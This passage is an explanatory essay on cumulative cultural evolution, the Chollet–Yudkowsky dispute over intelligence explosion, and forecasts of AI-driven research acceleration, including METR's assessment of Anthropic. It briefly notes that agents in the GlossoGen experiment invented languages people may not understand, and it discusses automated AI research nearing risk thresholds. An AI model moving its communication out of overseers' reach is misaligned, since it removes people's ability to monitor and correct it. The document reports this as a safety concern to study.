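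Their evidence on diversity includes a study by Winkler and colleagues, who combined US patents with census data from 1880 to 1940. Counties with more people produced more patents per head, and the effect was stronger in counties with a greater variety of surnames, a rough measure of differences in background. People with the same surname also patented more if they lived in a more varied county. Because inventive people may have moved to such places, the researchers also studied immigration that depended on accidents such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways.

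### How a population can lose a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned the idea into a simple model. N people practise a skill, such as making fish-hooks. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best of them, but most do worse and a few, by luck or experiment, do better. The average skill, z, then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far the most common result falls below the teacher's skill, and β is how widely the results spread. The model assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The average result is then 0.577β above the most common one, and the best of N people is about β ln N above the average. Each generation therefore starts with a teacher who is about β ln N better than average, loses α in copying, and gets back 0.577β.

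Suppose 1,000 people have an average skill of 100, and β is 1. The best of them has a skill of about 106.9. If α is 7, the next generation averages 106.9 − 7 + 0.6, or 100.5, so the skill improves. If the skill is harder to copy and α is 9, the average falls to 98.5 and keeps falling.

A skill neither improves nor declines when the population size is N* = e^(α/β − 0.577). Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* simulates an easier skill, with α/β of 7, and a harder one, with α/β of 9. N* is about 616 for the easier skill and about 4,550 for the harder one. About one learner in 1,100 surpasses the teacher at the easier skill, and about one in 8,100 at the harder one, so a small population will often have nobody who does.

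| Number of learners | Change per generation, easier skill (α = 7, β = 1) | Change per generation, harder skill (α = 9, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| 50,000 | +4.4 | +2.4 |

Because the formula contains the logarithm of N, multiplying the number of learners by ten adds only 2.3β to the change, whether the population grows from 500 to 5,000 or from 5 million to 50 million. A larger β also helps, so a population benefits when people misunderstand their teachers in different ways, as long as others can recognise the lucky mistakes.

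### Tasmania and Oceania

Henrich built the model to explain a puzzle in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared soon afterwards. Stone tools meanwhile became somewhat finer.

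Henrich estimates that only 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians could have learned any one skill. In the table, when the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 1,000, the harder skill goes from improving slowly to declining, while the easier one keeps improving. He rejects the explanation that a cold coast made complicated tools useless, because people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. The Fuegian population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanian one and had contact with larger groups to the north.

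Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They say bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and shell necklaces, which were all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt the model's assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents, and simulations with only that kind of learning show no effect of population size.

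The second objection is weaker than it looks. If people copy the best expert only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of Henrich's equation is multiplied by p. Change is slower, but N* stays the same unless p is zero. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, cites evidence that people in small societies do learn first from their parents and then from anyone who is visibly better. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper, though, and the argument about bone points is serious.

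Comparisons across many societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two supported Henrich. In one, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger populations had more complex toolkits among ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same among 40 groups of farmers and herders. Four of the other six studies linked toolkits only to environmental risk, such as the danger of food running out. *Expanding the causal menu* also reports that among hunter-gatherers, risk predicts toolkits better than population density does.

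Henrich and colleagues answer that the effect depends on how many people share information, which a census doesn't measure, and that neighbouring hunter-gatherer groups share a lot. That could explain why the effect shows up on islands and among farmers. It also makes the theory hard to test until somebody measures the contact between groups. Laboratory experiments support the theory better, since larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill on unfamiliar tasks.

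The argument about AI doesn't depend on the disputed claim that population size makes a difference. Nobody could work out a 14-step arrow alone from scratch, let alone a computer chip, so any newcomer, however intelligent, has to start from what others have left behind.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, used this idea to argue against runaway AI in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

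Chollet starts from the claim that intelligence always fits a particular situation. No problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, a result known as the "no free lunch" theorem. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

Yudkowsky replies that the real world isn't a random sample of all possible problems, because it has patterns. His example is a rule that, after h heads and t tails, gives the next coin toss a probability of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) of landing heads, which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule can't beat guessing if the coin is fair, but it adjusts to any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts a 73% chance of heads. People are more general still, which is how they were able to walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of a new situation, but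 says this could mean three days rather than 30 years. He is right about the theorem, but how much experience a mind needs is an empirical question, and for a new drug or a new particle the answer may well be years.

Chollet then argues that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Children who grow up without human contact never develop normal abilities, and a potential genius born 10,000 years ago would have had few of these resources. People with extremely high IQs also don't solve major problems in proportion to their scores. He concludes that the environment limits people more than their brains do, and that an AI with a superhuman brain would do no better than a smart person.

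Yudkowsky thinks geniuses are a poor guide to what an AI could do, because all human brains have nearly the same design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, too few for evolution to build on. He thinks an AI could differ from people far more than Einstein differed from his neighbours. He also asks why the same argument wouldn't prove that humans can't do much better than chimpanzees, who live in an environment too.

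The chimpanzee comparison is partly circular, since Henrich and Muthukrishna credit much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture. People on AI forums have drawn opposite forecasts from this. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build up knowledge. He concluded that humans' sudden success is weak evidence about AI, which developers try to make more useful at every stage. A 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, *Musings on Cumulative Cultural Evolution and AI*, discussed a model in which bigger brains and learning from others reinforce each other once copying is accurate enough. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the post, took it as a reason to expect jumps in AI progress. He reasoned that if evolution happened to find the right mix of individual and social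 learning and progress then took off, the same could happen in AI.

Chollet infers from the role of culture that no single AI will design a better one, just as no single person can, and that civilisation will do it over a long time. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which had recently taken three days to surpass everything people had learned about Go. He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online, as evidence that adding more brains doesn't always help much. But Kasparov had studied other people's games all his life, so he was using chess culture as much as his opponents were. AlphaGo Zero is the stronger example, though it needed a game with exact rules and a clear winner. The mathematical proofs of 2026 extended its success to one more field where answers can be checked perfectly, but they drew heavily on human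 theories.

The last step of Chollet's argument is that science already improves itself, since better instruments and theories help produce more of both, yet it progresses only linearly despite ever larger inputs. He argues that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that researchers need longer training to master narrower fields. In an interview from AI Podcast Clips, *François Chollet*, he agrees that self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

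Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks because people found ways around them. He broadly agrees that scientific progress has recently been linear, but blames bureaucracy and the need for every new human brain to learn from scratch. AI avoids the second problem because its weights can be copied. As for bottlenecks, he guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but ran their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times as fast.

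That guess implies a value for f, the share of research time spent thinking rather than waiting for experiments, which could be measured. Thinking 1,000 times as fast speeds up research by a factor of 1/(1 − f + f/1,000). To get a factor of 50, f has to be 98%. If f is 80%, research goes only five times as fast, and if f is 50%, twice as fast. Faster researchers could choose smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky notes, which would raise f. Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree more about how large the bottlenecks are than about whether they exist, and neither offered a measurement.

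Parts of Chollet's essay are out of date. He described AI systems as confined to narrow tasks like playing Go or labelling images, and imagined superhuman AI taking centuries of collective work. His point about bottlenecks has held up better, because in 2026 people at the leading companies were still choosing the research goals and checking the results, even though AI wrote most of the code.

### Specialised shortcuts

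The late evolutionary psychologist John Tooby had a different reason to doubt that anyone could simply build more intelligence. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), he argued that a program that makes a mind clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. The human brain works because evolution bundled together many such programs, such as those for judging distances, reading faces and avoiding infection. Each is a shortcut that ignores nearly all the available information. The programs can also conflict, as Tooby found halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when he needed to keep climbing but was terrified of falling.

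Tooby concluded that there was no master algorithm to discover, and that general intelligence wouldn't appear just because computers got bigger. Later experience counts against this, since developers now use much the same training methods for programming, physics and conversation, and larger models trained this way got better at all of them. But the models learned from text written by people whose brains had the shortcuts Tooby described, so they may have picked up what evolution produced without repeating the process. They may also have formed specialised parts of their own during training.

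Tooby expected engineers to build strange new specialized programs that detect relationships no person can see, and to join them into groups whose members understand one another. Evolution kept only programs that helped animals leave descendants, so it tried a tiny fraction of those that could exist.

### Whether the theory limits AI or favours it

An AI population could have several advantages in Henrich's model. A company can run 10,000 agents at once, and if they compare results daily, they complete about 9,000 rounds in the 25 years of a human generation. The company can also copy a model's weights exactly, so no skill is lost in copying.

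Exact copying does not produce progress by itself. It makes both α and β zero in the equation, so skill neither falls nor rises, and improvement has to come from agents that try something different. But it also lets a company save its best version and go back to it whenever the new ones are worse. With a saved copy, a small population can keep a difficult skill, though it takes longer than a large one to improve it.

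How much longer depends on how differently the agents think. Suppose each has one chance in 8,100 of improving on the saved version, as with the harder skill. If 10,000 agents make independent attempts, at least one succeeds in about 71% of rounds. If they think so much alike that they are equivalent to only ten independent agents, the group succeeds in about one round in 800. This is a real concern because models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended questions, and a company can't fix it by adding more copies of the same model.

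The model also assumes that learners can tell who is best. If they can't, they might as well copy at random, and lucky improvements don't spread. A proof checker identifies the best attempt immediately, but in history or business strategy it may take years to find out which idea was right, so large, fast populations have much less of an advantage.

The theory therefore gives more reason to expect rapid AI progress where attempts vary and can be checked quickly than elsewhere. It doesn't support the idea that machines can advance only as fast as human culture just because they learned from it. Muthukrishna himself thinks AI can find patterns that culture has missed, which is plausible because no person could read more than a tiny fraction of the text the models were trained on.

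### A plural intelligence explosion

In their 2026 essay in *Science*, Evans and his co-authors conclude from the history of collective intelligence that developers should put as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and groups of agents could have similar roles. Social scientists have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and disagreement affect results, but developers have used almost none of that research. Evans and his co-authors expect people to belong to these groups too, with billions of humans and eventually trillions of agents working in changing combinations.

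The essay relies on experiments with reasoning models, whose written reasoning looks like a debate. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary models. They used another language model to identify signs of conversation in the answers, such as asking and answering questions or switching perspective. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, they found that DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions 34.5 percentage points more often than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and switched perspective 21.3 points more often. For QwQ-32B and its ordinary counterpart, the gaps were 45.9 and 37.8 points.

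In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected its assumption about which molecule was involved and considered what else might happen at high heat. DeepSeek-V3 did neither and got the answer wrong. Correcting assumptions and considering alternatives were more common on harder problems. The model used as a judge also rated the voices in the reasoning models as differing more in personality and expertise.

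Kim and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether the debate causes the better answers, since these comparisons don't show that it does. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate when they strengthened an internal feature linked to expressing surprise in conversation. They then trained small models by reinforcement learning on a number puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and the right format, and the models' output began to include self-questioning. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, particularly early in reinforcement learning.

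This is good evidence that a model reasons better when it questions itself. It is less clear that "society" is the right word, because a mathematician working alone also stops to question their own work. All the voices come from one set of weights and probably share many of its mistakes. An internal debate can catch a careless error, but it adds no outside information.

The network scientist Petter Holme admires Evans's work but criticises the larger claim. His blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* argues that groups also have ways of becoming stupider, which may now roughly cancel out the ways they become smarter. If so, AI agents that learned everything from people could face the same limit. He cites the diminishing returns to academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't simply grow with the number of people. He admits that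 nobody knows whether this account or the optimistic one is true, and would rather people stopped reasoning from human society altogether, since AI may soon develop in directions that no longer resemble it. He also distrusts promises from people with a stake in the outcome, and Evans and his two co-authors belong to a research team at Google.

The diminishing returns are real, but they don't show that groups and stupidity are in balance. Science can slow down because the remaining problems are harder, even if scientists work together as well as ever. But Holme's advice about analogies is sound, and it applies to arguments for both slow progress and an explosion.

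### What teams of agents accumulate

Researchers have begun to test directly whether AI agents can build up a culture. *TerraLingua* (2026) put language-model agents in a simulated world where they could make artefacts and leave them for others. When the agents were under pressure to survive, had limited mental capacity and could share what they made, they extended one another's work over time, wrote down norms and set up institutions. In other conditions the societies collapsed or stopped developing. It is surprising that limits helped, since agents with unlimited memory might be expected to accumulate more.

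*GlossoGen* (2026) had agents invent languages for a shared task. Only sufficiently strong models could develop one, but some of the languages then passed to new agents, including agents that couldn't have invented them alone. Inheriting what one couldn't have invented is the central pattern of the collective brain. The result shows that current models have the ingredients for a culture that accumulates, but not that improvements build up over many generations. It also raises a safety problem, because people may be unable to understand agents that communicate in their own language.

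Teams can also agree without learning anything. *Debate or Vote* (2025), by Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Yixuan Li, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of voting when several agents answer a question together. Across seven benchmarks, voting alone accounted for most of the improvement that others had credited to debate. In the paper's mathematical model, agents persuade one another, but discussion by itself leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged, however many rounds it lasts.

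*Debate or Vote* models agents that have only one another's opinions to go on. A team that can run a program or check a proof gets new information at every step, and can keep partial results that pass the check. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes proof had that advantage, so their success doesn't contradict the paper. It suggests that a team accumulates knowledge when it chooses what to keep by some test other than its members' agreement.

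### Whether people keep what machines discover

If people don't understand a machine's discovery, they can't build on it themselves. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well such discoveries spread. They paid 1,155 people to find routes through networks in which each of ten moves won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because these led to moves worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected them to miss this strategy.

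They organised the participants into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. These machines had practised on 1,000 networks in the five minutes people took to practise on six. Each player in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and then recorded moves for the next generation. Players knew that some of their possible teachers might be machines, but not which ones.

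Of the 600 people in the populations without machines, one found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners picked a machine as their teacher, and people in all 15 populations learned the strategy at least for a time. The strategy survived through every later generation in nine populations and died out in the other six. In each generation, about 30% to 50% of people in the mixed populations could also explain it in words, so many of them were doing more than imitating moves.

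The result is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. Learners could identify the best teachers by their scores, and the strategy could be explained in one sentence. Even so, six of the 15 populations lost it within four generations. In a simulation of the same process, machines gave people a lasting advantage only when a strategy was hard for humans to discover but not too hard to pass on. The advantage did not last when learners chose their teachers at random.

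Outside the laboratory, machine discoveries vary widely in how easily people can learn them. Go players have improved since AlphaGo, and chess grandmasters have learned new ideas from a few positions taken from a program. The Riemann proof is much harder to pass on, since even specialists are still working out what it does. AlphaFold may be even harder to learn from. Brinkmann and colleagues note that it hasn't yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. Biologists can use its predictions but couldn't make them without the program.

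## What forecasts assume about growth, feedback and discovery

Forecasters have to put numbers on arguments about self-improving machines, inherited ideas and slow institutions before they can get a date from them. Even when they look at the same charts, their dates can differ by years, often because they assume different values for one or two numbers that the charts don't contain.

### Extending a trend

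The simplest forecast extends the trend in past results. This requires no theory of why AI improves, but the forecaster still has to decide which rate of improvement will continue and what level of performance counts as reaching the milestone.

According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets. The table starts from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach two possible targets at each rate.

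| Target | Tenfold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2030 |

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, at first used time horizons to predict when a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has huge weaknesses, because it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does.

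They now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double and assume it will keep doubling at that pace. Suppose uplift is measured at 1.4 in May and 1.8 in November. The part above 1 has doubled in six months, so a year later uplift would be 4.2. But if the May measurement was 0.2 too high and the true figure was 1.2, the part above 1 has quadrupled, and the same rule gives 13.8, more than three times the first forecast.

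A trend can also speed up because its parts are growing at different rates. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 that triples every year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, growing 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Anyone who extrapolates that acceleration is assuming a speed-up that neither company has shown.

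More frequent model releases can also be mistaken for faster progress, because they fill in the record of best scores sooner. Epoch AI addressed this in its April test for acceleration by repeating the analysis on four versions of the data, including one that drew a line between successive record-holders. Its broad conclusions held for all four.

### When AI does the research

A trend includes whatever feedback was already at work, but it can't say what happens when the feedback gets stronger. For that, economists use an equation that turns research effort into progress:

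growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the software level, measured as the capability a company gets from each unit of computing power. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort gives about 1.5 times the progress. The exponent β describes how quickly the easy improvements run out. Each doubling of A cuts the growth from a given effort by about 29% if β = 0.5 and about 46% if β = 0.9.

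As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. If AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R rises with A. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1, and each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the last. With β = 0.9, it is proportional to A^(−0.3), and each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last.

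The table shows how long A takes to grow if the first doubling takes six months.

| Growth in A | β = 0.5 | Steady doubling | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 26 months | 30 months | 47 months |
| About 1,000-fold | 45 months | 60 months | 15 years |
| About 1 million-fold | 67 months | 10 years | 136 years |

With β = 0.5, the equation makes A infinite after about seven and a half years, so something outside the equation must stop the growth before then. But A reaches 32 times its starting value only four months sooner than it would with steady doubling. A self-sustaining loop can therefore look much like steady doubling for the first two years.

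Past data could in principle show which case applies. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the logarithmic growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability sixfold a year. If research effort grew fourfold a year over the same period, λ/β is ln 6/ln 4, or 1.3, and the loop speeds up, but if effort grew eightfold, the ratio is 0.86 and the loop slows down. Research effort combines people, chips and now AI, and outsiders don't have good figures for any of them.

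### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured β for several industries. They found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and that across the US economy, the growth produced by a given research effort halves about every 13 years.

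"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is less discouraging for AI than its title suggests. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year while chip density rose by about 35% a year, so β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find as technology improves, was only about 0.2. For the economy as a whole it was about 3. The paper assumes that λ is 1, meaning that doubling the number of researchers doubles research output. On that assumption, if every doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have sped up enormously, even though ideas were getting harder to find. With β near 3, progress would have slowed despite the same feedback. Whether this difficulty prevents AI progress from accelerating therefore depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the supply of researchers grows. Nobody has a reliable value of β for AI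 software.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, made the fullest academic case against runaway growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He thinks it is an extraordinary claim that growth will keep accelerating over many generations of machines, so its supporters need strong evidence. He then gives reasons to expect growth to slow, most of which correspond to terms in the equation. Ideas become harder to find, which means a larger β. Bottlenecks keep R from rising in proportion to A, and physical limits cap A. He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the quantities engineers improve, so even an explosive rise in A might bring only moderate gains in ability.

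Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, at least for a claim about many generations. Much smaller improvements would still matter, though. If A could rise only 32-fold before it reached a physical limit, there would be no singularity, but a company could still train its current best model for about 3% of the original cost.

### Experiments and judgment

Research also needs experiments, and AI can't speed those up just by thinking faster. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of thinking and experiments. If thinking rises with A while the number of experiments stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(0.3−β). With β = 0.5, growth slows instead of accelerating, because each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, rather than 7% less time as it did without the limit on experiments.

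It is disputed whether the number of experiments would stay fixed. Better software reduces the compute needed for training, so the same chips can run more experiments of a given size. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models, each one needs more compute as those models grow. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and chips could replace one another fairly easily. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, more of one was of little use without more of the other. The same data therefore support either forecast, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

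Forecasts quantify the inheritance claim through *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments. A researcher who picks experiments that are twice as informative learns twice as much from the same chips, so taste matters most when chips are scarce. If models inherit conventional judgment from human text and can't improve on it, their taste should level off near that of a good human researcher, and scarce chips will hold back progress. If they can learn from the results of thousands of experiments, their taste may keep improving. AI research suits this kind of learning because many of its experiments finish within hours or days.

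### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the most direct measurement so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on headcount, computing power, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

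In its main calculation, METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With other reasonable choices of data and method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

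Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the first explanation is right, 1.9 is probably too high. A third possibility is that Anthropic really did speed up more than its rivals, in which case a forecast for the whole industry should use 1.4.

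METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. If AI accounts for barely half of the increase, the factor is 1.5. If the all-developer figure of 1.4 is the right starting point instead, 80% of the increase gives a factor of 1.3.

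Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people who used the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice their estimate from a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR considered this very weak evidence, because the figures came from quick Slack polls and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

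In the feedback equation, with λ = 0.6 and half the weight on experiments, 12 times as much labour makes progress only 12^0.3, or 2.1, times as fast. A 1.7-fold speed-up would take roughly six times as much labour. The staff's answers and METR's estimate are therefore compatible, at least for these values, which nobody has measured.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and technical employees who somehow did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers that very unlikely for the models Anthropic had at the time.

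Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the gain from code instead. Anthropic had reported that each engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones, and found that researchers' total output then more than doubled in every standard economic model he tried. To illustrate, if code has a weight of one-third in research output, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), which is 2. But AI may write longer code than people do. If half of all the code engineers now merge is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and output rises only about 1.6-fold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

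Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study, because Anthropic removed it from the report of about 100 pages that METR had given the company. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, according to METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view had changed several times as it learned more.

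According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to take the 80% figure on trust. METR said that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

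The study went against Anthropic's interests in some respects. METR said publicly that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

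### Google's slower acceleration

A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant overall speed-up in its research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that Google surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards.

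That is 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only about six months of data after April, the test could easily have missed a real change of that size. The report is therefore good evidence against a large acceleration at Google, but weak evidence against a modest one. The 30% increase is close to METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, although the two indexes contain different tests.

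Google's data on how its staff work is more helpful. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes that people handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but about 88% still needed human work. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs had gone wrong, so a company can have AI write most of its code and still depend on people for the steps that limit its speed.

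Gemini 4 Argon, the model that Google released with the report, scored above the trend. Google credited more computing power and investment, which AI's help with research doesn't explain. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't establish feedback, because progress can also speed up when rising revenue pays for more chips and staff, even if AI does no more of the research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but a company can also spend money on experiments, data and people.

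The company's leaders soon sounded more optimistic. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in late November that advances in recursive self-improvement had contributed to faster development and better models. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure for the effect. The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements. He may also have been using "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that assists researchers, which the October report had already described.

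### From a measurement to a date

METR's estimate changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within days. The project's main milestone is a *superhuman AI researcher*, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the most bullish of the forecasters had given this milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a great deal (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

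They used several methods, which rest on different assumptions:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Taste keeps improving at the recent pace |
| Continue the rise in staff's reported productivity | Mid-2028 | Staff can judge their own productivity |
| Continue Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated each research task | Late 2027 | The last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones |
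| Keep only the simulated futures in which AI has already sped up progress 1.7-fold | February 2027 | METR's estimate and its 80% are about right |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of these methods draw on information from one company, Anthropic, over about a year. If Anthropic's experience is unusual, they will all be wrong. The first three are cautious in that they leave out any further speed-up from automation, but they also assume that nothing gets harder. An AI that can do 90% of research tasks may still struggle with the rest for a long time.

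The last and most ambitious method uses the project's model to generate many possible futures, each with its own values for quantities such as the exponents in the feedback equation. The forecasters discarded the futures that didn't match METR's result and looked at when the rest reached the milestone. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of the futures they had kept.

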